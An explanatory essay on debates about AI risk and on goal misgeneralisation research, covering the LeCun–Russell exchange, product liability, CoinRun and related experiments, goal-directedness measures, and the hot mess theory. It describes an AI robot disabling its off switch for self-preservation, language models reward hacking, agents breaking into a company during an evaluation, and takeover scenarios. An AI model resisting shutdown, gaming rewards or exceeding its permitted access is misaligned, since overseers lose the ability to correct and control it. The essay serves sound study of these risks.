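LeCun wrote in 2016 that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design". He compared such design to building a car with no brakes and a 1000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in the *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Russell and others challenged LeCun on Facebook, and a forum user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

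Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and for certain if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is one in a million. As Russell put it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." Like Omohundro's chess robot, this one needs no survival instinct to prevent its own shutdown.

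Pinker's bee fits this account well. It dies because its death helps the colony, and a robot that could deliver the coffee only by destroying itself would also have a reason to destroy itself.

LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. Suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for pressing the button, on the same scale as the reward for the coffee. Pressing it is now worth 1 − *c*, so the robot presses only if *c* is smaller than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If *p* is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to deter it, and any sensible designer would make the penalty far larger. Zador pointed out that people would also penalize a robot that killed someone, by retaliating against it.

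This deals with the button, but Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he was trying to prevent this too. A penalty for hurting people doesn't stop a less powerful robot from locking the kitchen door behind it to keep people away from the switch. The designers could penalise that as well, or add a general rule against making the robot harder to switch off, but then they have to define "harder" for every situation the robot might meet.

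LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if the robot has only one cup to fetch and can be sure it has done so, but not if its job is to fetch coffee all day.

His evidence from animals has a different problem, since it concerns an urge to dominate and Russell's robot has none. He argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones because orangutans, which don't live in groups, show no such urge. The robot removes one person who might switch it off, and it would ignore that person if the switch didn't exist.

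### Fixing the objective afterwards

LeCun allowed that engineers might not get everything right the first time. Early jetliners lost their wings, he said, and early cars had no seat belts. He expects designers to update a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge. He thinks this should be easier than governing people, because designers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas lawmakers can only threaten people with punishment.

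His example was Facebook, where he worked. The company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point. Facebook's software wasn't especially clever, but it reached billions of people, and competent engineers had still given it the wrong objective.

The Facebook case refutes the idea that only idiots release powerful systems with bad objectives, but it also shows that a company can replace an objective when it wants to. Facebook's software could not stop its engineers from changing it, whereas a sufficiently capable coffee robot would resist a new objective for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. LeCun identified this as the likely point of disagreement. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that had a badly designed objective,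 could not be modified, and was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

He went further and claimed that "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, arguing that people created corporations to make a profit, and fossil-fuel companies then outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them damaging the climate. Pinker later gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Climate change may or may not be able to end humanity, but on either explanation it is a very serious threat that nobody designed.

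LeCun's last proposed defence against a dangerous AI is another AI. In 2016 he suggested, in a passage he marked as not really serious, that a specialised AI could destroy a rogue general one because all the specialised AI's computing power would go to that job. He repeated the proposal in 2019 without the disclaimer. He also suggested that if an AI became too clever for people to set its objective, an equally powerful AI could set it instead. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a *generative adversarial network*, a system in which one neural network makes fake images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones.

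Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers stop updating the discriminator while the image-generating network keeps learning, that network ends up making nearly the same image repeatedly because it has found one that scores well. An AI that learned from a fixed AI judge might similarly learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Engineers can keep training the judge, but then it has to improve as fast as the system it is judging.

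Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not. If the remaining 0.1% means the death of eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives. Pinker distrusts calculations like this because they seem to justify worrying about anything that isn't logically impossible, including "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea.

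Bengio worried that as systems became more powerful, they could exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more harm, leaving people less time to react. He later became one of the most alarmed researchers in the field, but Goldman (2026) reports that his recent research has improved his outlook "by a big margin".

### LeCun's verdict on today's systems

In 2019 LeCun could also reply that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without further reference to the objective. That reply is much weaker now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

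In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that "we will still be their boss", because people will use them as tools and tell them what to work on. Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, describes the design he favours, a system that pursues explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. He thinks this would make it safe by construction. He compares the remaining risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

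He is much more critical of current products and believes that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. He may mean mainly that they are unpredictable, since he tells Manyika that some prompts will always be unlike anything in a model's training, and that the model may respond to them with nonsense. Even so, this belief is hard to reconcile with his trust in engineers not to release unsafe designs, because if he is right, many of the world's most sought-after engineers have spent years building one and selling it to the public.

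LeCun and Russell now agree more than their argument suggests. Neither thinks the industry can make its present designs safe just by being careful. Russell wants to replace the *standard model*, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, and LeCun wants to replace language models. They disagree about the replacement, since LeCun's machines would still have explicit objectives and Russell's would be uncertain what people want.

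### Bridges that don't fall down

Pinker often quotes a remark of Russell's against him: "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down." Engineers just call it building bridges. Pinker concludes that AI that avoids idiotic disasters is just AI, and that its builders need no special warning. Russell instead wants AI researchers to include safety in what they mean by AI, as civil engineers include staying up in what they mean by a bridge. He thinks AI researchers haven't yet done so, and calls the standard model "simply bad engineering".

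They both want safety included in the definition of "well-designed", but defining the term that way doesn't show that any developer can meet the standard. A collapsing bridge can hurt the people underneath whether or not it counts as a proper bridge. Bridge engineers can calculate the load on a beam before anyone drives over it, and they can learn from a long record of collapses, but AI developers have no comparable calculation to predict what a trained network will do in a new situation.

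Pinker also relies on a "culture of safety" in advanced societies. Russell replies that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could go wrong. In a nuclear plant, for example, somebody has to ask what would happen if molten sodium leaked into the water. Pinker accepts this but doesn't think that warnings about an AI running cancer experiments on the whole human race belong in the same category, and he worries that they distract clever people from climate change and pandemics. Russell treats such stories as thought experiments that show what is wrong with a proposed objective, just as a philosopher might use an extreme case to show that pleasure isn't the only good.

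Their forecasts were fairly close. Russell said in 2020 that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and restrict further development. But he thought this good outcome depended on people taking the danger seriously.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that neither property guarantees the other. For example, reliable components can interact in a way that causes an accident.

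One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement probably set off the sensors meant to detect the ground. Such false signals were normal, so neither the legs nor the sensors had broken. The software was programmed to treat a signal from those sensors as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

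A safety feature can cause the same sort of accident. Suppose the warehouse company fits its robot with a sensor that makes it freeze whenever a person comes within two metres. During a fire, the staff run for the exit as the robot is passing through the doorway. Every part, including the brakes, works as designed, so the robot freezes and blocks their way out.

This makes it harder to rely on testing. Pinker would "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. But as Russell pointed out, Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic fault. A mathematical proof would have found that fault, because arithmetic has an exact specification. For a powerful AI, the testers would need to know how the program interacts with the rest of the world, which they can't fully simulate. A test can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's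 agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. These problems are no reason to test less, but passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than Pinker suggests.

### What the public is entitled to expect

European product law already separates safety from competence. Under the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, courts must judge whether a product is defective by its safety, not its fitness for use. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what a particular buyer hoped for.

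The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It treats AI developers as manufacturers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, as DataGuidance reports, but applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Under this test, the dead robot and the clumsy robot aren't defective just because they are useless. The unguarded robot that runs over a cleaner is very probably defective. Its maker couldn't escape liability by printing a warning on it, and a court would also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker losing concentration. The law is less help with the literal robot, because even if a court found it defective, the company couldn't claim for the pallets the robot threw out. The directive compensates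 only natural persons and doesn't cover property used exclusively for work.

A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, whatever the manufacturer intended. Liability is "without fault", so the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can therefore find that excellent engineers made a defective product. How well a product does its job matters directly only when its purpose is to prevent damage. A smoke alarm that doesn't detect smoke, for example, fails to provide the expected safety.

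Courts know roughly how safe a ladder should be, but they still have to work out how safe the public is entitled to expect an AI agent to be, and they will mostly do so after someone has been hurt. Having to pay damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but damages can't compensate anyone for a disaster with no survivors.

### The doomed climber

Correcting mistakes as they appear works for jetliners because a crash leaves plenty of people alive to investigate it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that the same approach could make things worse with AI. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. It is better to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would still fall, but from a height that might kill her.

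Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safeguards increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

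It seems to follow that we shouldn't add safeguards. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they find the conclusion surprisingly hard to avoid. If the reasoning is sound, engineers who fix every small fault may only be ensuring that the first big one occurs in a much more powerful machine.

LeCun and Pinker would reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that achieving near-perfect safety is like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while causing damage requires no aim. If AI's power to do harm has no upper limit, safety would have to become almost perfect to keep up. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a failure that kills 10,000 people is certain.

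The argument also considers only the first failure, which is a problem even if that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that you should save the village, but reply that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain and an early one might prompt people to take more care.

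But this reply assumes that people learn from small disasters. Elsewhere, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up with the technology. If they can't, allowing an early failure harms more people without preventing later failures. If they can, it makes sense to look for ways to learn that don't kill anyone.

Some safeguards prevent harm and also help once something has gone wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because they make a fall less likely and the climber can also grab them on the way down. In the case of the literal robot, a locked loading-bay door keeps the stock inside, and the managers learn that the robot has the wrong goal when they find boxes heaped against the door in the morning. A night porter who quietly put the boxes back on the shelves would be more like the chalk,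 because the managers would not find out about the wrong goal.

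## CoinRun and block towers, two tests that separate ability from goal

The arguments about chess robots, nannies and coffee robots mostly concern machines that nobody has built, but researchers have run experiments on real AI systems that measure ability and goal separately. In the best known experiment, a small neural network learned to play a video game well. When the researchers changed the levels, it still played skillfully but went to a place where it got no reward. In later experiments, researchers gave language models a goal and estimated how much of their ability the models used to pursue it.

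### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to collect a single coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well just by memorising a sequence of moves. The game's designers wanted to check whether an agent's skills carry over to levels it hasn't seen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun to check whether an agent's *goal* carries over too. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level, so the reward matched what they wanted. But in every training level, they put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

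The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the monsters and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions, and the agent had learned to go right.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a term Rohin Shah suggested. It happens when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck in the new levels has the more ordinary problem that its skills didn't carry over.

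The literal warehouse robot has a different fault from the CoinRun agent. Its programmers wrote down the wrong goal, so it scores well by their measure while it empties the building. The CoinRun agent scores badly by the measure used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risk, also treats the two faults as separate problems and uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation.

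Language models can also have the literal robot's fault. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models small grid puzzles with two scores, a reward the model could observe and a hidden score that reflected safety. In one puzzle the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward but only 13.39 on the hidden score. A model can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. In a puzzle that tested whether models would resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got roughly the highest possible safety score only because it mistook the interruption symbol for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had picked the item up.

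### How much variety was enough

Langosco and colleagues trained more agents to see how persistent the CoinRun error was, varying how often the coin appeared somewhere other than the end of the level. Moving it in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the results. Moving it in more levels helped further.

An agent that runs to the right will bump into some coins by chance, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. The agent that had only found coins at the end during training missed them slightly less often than that, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

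Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. An agent that kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there, went for the coin, while a standard agent repeated the original mistake.

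The problem was harder to fix in a second game, where the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained it with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner, and it still ran to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, so running to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept running there until they made the region quite large.

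So a little variety in training fixed one game and another needed a lot, although both are very simple. Someone had to know what to vary in each game, which was easy with the coin because the researchers had arranged the coincidence themselves. Developers who train a model on a vast range of tasks may not know which things always appeared together.

### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to head for the wall that the coin had always been beside. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

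This agent has two parts, though. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is coming. Training uses those estimates to adjust the actor. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the actor had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different wrong goals, so the agent had no single equivalent of the address a driver types into Grace's satnav.

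In some tests it isn't clear what the right goal was. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so its choice came from the network's inductive bias, as in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks.

The mouse also played a game in which it collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a mouse that grabbed every key it saw did well. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed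 in a corner of the screen. The mouse had learned to pursue keys, an instrumental goal, even when collecting more of them no longer helped.

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. The training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in new situations, and there must be a substitute goal that correlates with the real goal in training but not later. They consider both conditions common. A network may learn the substitute because it is simpler, or because it gives more frequent feedback, as keys did compared with chests.

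*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which the substitute would be harder to spot. Suppose engineers train a system to label computer code, using only correct labels. The system might learn to predict the correct label or the label the engineers would give. Either would score perfectly in training, so the correct labels don't determine which one it learns, but the two would differ on code written to fool the engineers.

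### Is going right a goal?

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell whether an agent like the one in CoinRun has a goal or only a habit of pressing the right-hand button. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for a goal, though we may not know which. The other is that it is a *device*, a fixed set of responses to whatever is in front of it. If an agent earns little reward in the new situation, but a goal explains its path better than a device does, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation.

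They checked this definition on paths they had generated on a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led efficiently to the goal's former location, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. Other paths wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, and for these the probability was about 0.07.

The calculation works on a small grid because the goal can only be one of a few hundred squares. It quickly becomes impossible in anything more complicated, and nobody has a good list of all the goals a neural network might have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check that scores each agent on both the right goal and the suspected wrong one. An agent that does badly on the right goal but well on the wrong one hasn't simply lost its skill. But this check only works if somebody has already thought of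 the wrong goal.

The word "goal" is also used in a fairly weak sense here. The researchers say they haven't shown that the network contains any process that searches for ways to reach the end of the level. A large collection of responses such as "jump when there is a gap ahead" might produce the same behavior. In that case, the agent would be more like Grace's house-tidying machine than Omohundro's chess robot, and it wouldn't tend to look for new ways to go right.

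### What a game agent can and can't show

The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the second step of Kruel's argument, that intelligently designed systems don't behave intelligently as an unintended consequence. Nobody intended the agent to run past the coin, but it did so skilfully on levels it had never seen.

Bensinger had described this combination of intended skill and accidental direction, and here it occurred in a real system, so it would not help Kruel to answer that the researchers intended the skill. His better reply is that the error appeared as soon as anyone moved the coin, and that a small change to the training largely removed it. This supports his view that people would notice and correct bad goals in early systems.

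The experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe, because the agent can only press the buttons of a game. It has no information about the researchers or the computer it runs on, so it can't hide its goal during testing or protect itself from retraining. The worst it can do is miss a coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, since a capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. But it can only do this if such situations are within its reach. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is harmless, and so is the literal robot while it is behind a locked door.

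The experiment shows that a trained network can act capably while pursuing the wrong goal, even when the reward is correct. It doesn't measure how often this happens in large systems.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) have since produced a similar failure in language models, described in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a set of multiple-choice questions. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each question. The questions were the same under both labels.

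They first trained the model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses to answer under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, using only questions with label A and rewarding correct answers. The model soon replied as Alice every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero.

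The reward was correct and the training worked, yet the model became useless in cases the training didn't cover. It can't have lost the ability to answer, because the questions were the same. Refusing to answer is hardly a goal, though, so the researchers also tried a version closer to CoinRun. Instead of refusing, each character gives the letter *after* the correct one, such as C when the answer is B. To do this consistently, the model has to know the right answer. Training under one label again made performance worse under the other.

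In another version, the labels were years. After training on 2025 tasks, the model did better on those but still did poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on them but didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks. This counts against LeCun's plan to update a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge, because each update might correct only the cases that had already gone wrong.

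Barzdukas and colleagues built these flaws in on purpose and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a less contrived case. The correct answer to every training question was in position A, so rewarding correct answers taught the models to aim for that position. Further training on questions without this bias reversed the effect, but unevenly.

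### Measuring how much ability a model uses

The CoinRun agent put its skill into the wrong goal. A system can also have the right goal and put only part of its ability into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal its *goal-directedness*. They measure it like this:

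goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. One model is good enough at measuring to average 17 cm if it uses its ability fully, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A weaker model could average at most 16 cm, and it does. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1, so it is more goal-directed than the first model even though it is less competent and builds lower towers.

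A model that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

That is a real risk, because nobody can directly observe the score a model would get with full use of its ability. Everitt and colleagues estimate that score by splitting the task into parts. In their experiments, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. The researchers first ask the model only to find the height of a single block, and they record its error. They then simulate the whole task 10,000 times. Each simulation adds errors like the model's to the true heights, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records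 the height of the tower. The average tower height shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did when measuring was its only job.

### Eight models and a few blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In addition to building the two-block tower, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. Another task also required it to build these towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong and 20% of the updates it received included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

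These tasks are not very demanding, since there are only 15 ways to divide five blocks into two towers. Yet most of the models fell short of what they could do, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain.

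In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, but it proceeded anyway and built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was its only task. When it also had to plan the towers, it did no better than the other models, so its goal-directedness was lower than theirs despite its greater skill.

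The researchers considered several other explanations. One was that the models lose track of long conversations. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so length wasn't the main problem. Another possible explanation was that the models don't understand how the parts fit together. The records suggest that they nearly always had the right approach, although all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it remained far below its estimated best.

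The formula can't rule out another explanation. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, in which case a model that measures each block once and moves on might be pursuing a goal of its own very effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A low score could therefore mean that a model leaves its ability unused, or that it uses its ability for something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

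The score also doesn't reveal whether a model falls short in the same way each time, which is a matter of its error-incoherence.

### Should anyone find this reassuring?

These results could somewhat reassure a sceptic. A plan to seize power would require a huge amount of tedious checking, and a model that doesn't repeat its block measurements seems unlikely to carry one out. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI that uses unsafe means to pursue a long-term goal.

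But the results come from testing early-2025 models on simple tasks with toy blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before anyone treats goal-directedness as a well-established property. They also point out that developers could use their measure as a training target. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because these kept inventing the replies the test program was supposed to give. Developers have since built many agents on reasoning models.

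Low goal-directedness isn't always safe, either. A warehouse robot that can check whether anyone is in the aisle, but usually doesn't, is more dangerous than one that always checks. An agent that leaves its ability unused is less likely to pursue a bad goal all the way to a disaster, but more likely to cause an accident while pursuing a good one.

### Wrong moves on a wrong map

Everitt and colleagues judged the models entirely by their behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) also examined the internal workings of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can inspect because OpenAI has published it. The researchers gave the model text maps of small mazes and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal.

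The agent made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests the agent was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, slightly less often than the 76% it managed without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.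 The model behaved like the mouse that hoarded keys, although nobody had trained the model to collect them.

The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. This network identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly and was poor at showing walls, but even in the largest mazes it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

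They could then check whether a bad move made sense on the model's own map. If the goal is directly above the model but the map shows it above and one square to the left, moving left is a mistake in the real maze but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Everitt and colleagues' method would struggle to explain such a move, because it looks the same from the outside whether the model is careless, is pursuing something else or is mistaken about where the goal is. The map provides some evidence that the model is mistaken about the goal's location, which helps to tell the clumsy warehouse robot from the literal one.

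The evidence has weaknesses. With only four possible moves, some bad moves would fit the map by luck. Some errors on the map may also come from the small network that decoded it rather than from the model. Most importantly, the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves, and the map might have little to do with that choice. When they altered the model's internal activity to shift the position of the goal, its behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once.

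Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use mazes in which fog hides most squares until the model gets near them, but they dropped the plan because the models did so badly. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a reasoning model of the kind that Everitt and colleagues left out, kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it had already seen. In its written reasoning, it focused on the next move and hardly mentioned earlier ones. The researchers suspect that it had never trained on similar problems, but they couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or failed to use it.

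## The "hot mess" study of how capable models fail

The CoinRun agent made much the same mistake whenever the researchers moved the coin. Language models are often less consistent, and may answer a hard question correctly once and then get it wrong in two different ways. This could reassure a sceptic about AI risk. A machine would have to pursue one goal for a long time to seize power, and a machine that acts differently on every attempt may be too disorganised to do that.

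In an essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google, proposed the *hot mess theory*, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He thinks the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes that a superintelligent machine would also be *supercoherent*, meaning that it would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. But humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, change their minds, sabotage their own plans and want conflicting things.

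### Fourteen scientists and sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with the help of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including one of the list-writers, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell any of the scientists his hypothesis.

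Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group thought an entity was, the less coherent the other group tended to think it. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and reports that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but had very different ideas about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question.

His instructions made that likely. He asked how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Simple things do well on the first measure just because they are easy to describe. In the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader pointed out that an oak tree may seem coherent, but if you put it in a box with a water lever, it won't pull the lever when it is thirsty. A woman who grows tomatoes, plays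 the accordion and sits on the parish council is much harder to sum up than an oak, but she isn't necessarily undermining herself.

The same reader suspected that the list of institutions was skewed. People list institutions they have heard of, and an institution can become famous by being clever or well organised, while those that are neither stay obscure. Among famous institutions, the cleverer ones will therefore tend to be less organised, even if the two qualities are unrelated in institutions generally.

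### How much a disorganised agent can do

Even if the survey is right, the essay contains a good reason not to be reassured by it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If one agent has 10 units of capability and applies all of them coherently, and another has 100 units but wastes half, their effective capabilities are 10 and 50. The second agent is five times as effective despite being half as coherent, and it would have to waste more than 90% of its capability to be less effective than the first.

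Although the units are imaginary, real machines could also become steadily less coherent and still become more dangerous, as long as their capability grew faster than their coherence fell. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and says researchers should measure effective capability directly. Goal-directedness, the share of an agent's ability that it uses towards a given goal, is one attempt to measure something like his fraction.

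A reader in the same discussion rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas. The amoebas worry that humans might wipe them out, but then decide there is little to fear because humans are a hot mess of conflicting aims. Meanwhile, humans pour bleach down the sink, mostly without thinking about amoebas. The reader concluded that anyone who finds incoherence comforting has to show that it grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in power, which the survey doesn't address.

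*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary and critique of the essay, makes a similar point about the US Congress, which the raters considered one of the least coherent institutions. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would presumably still find it useful to acquire resources and protect itself. The critique also quotes Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun study and prefers to ask how much a system influences its surroundings rather than how coherent it is.

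There is also a commercial reason to doubt that very capable machines would stay disorganised. Another reader of the essay proposed replacing "intelligence" in the standard arguments for AI risk with intelligence multiplied by coherence. He thought the arguments still work because developers select for the product of the two. A machine too disorganised to take over the world would also struggle to compete for customers with better organised machines.

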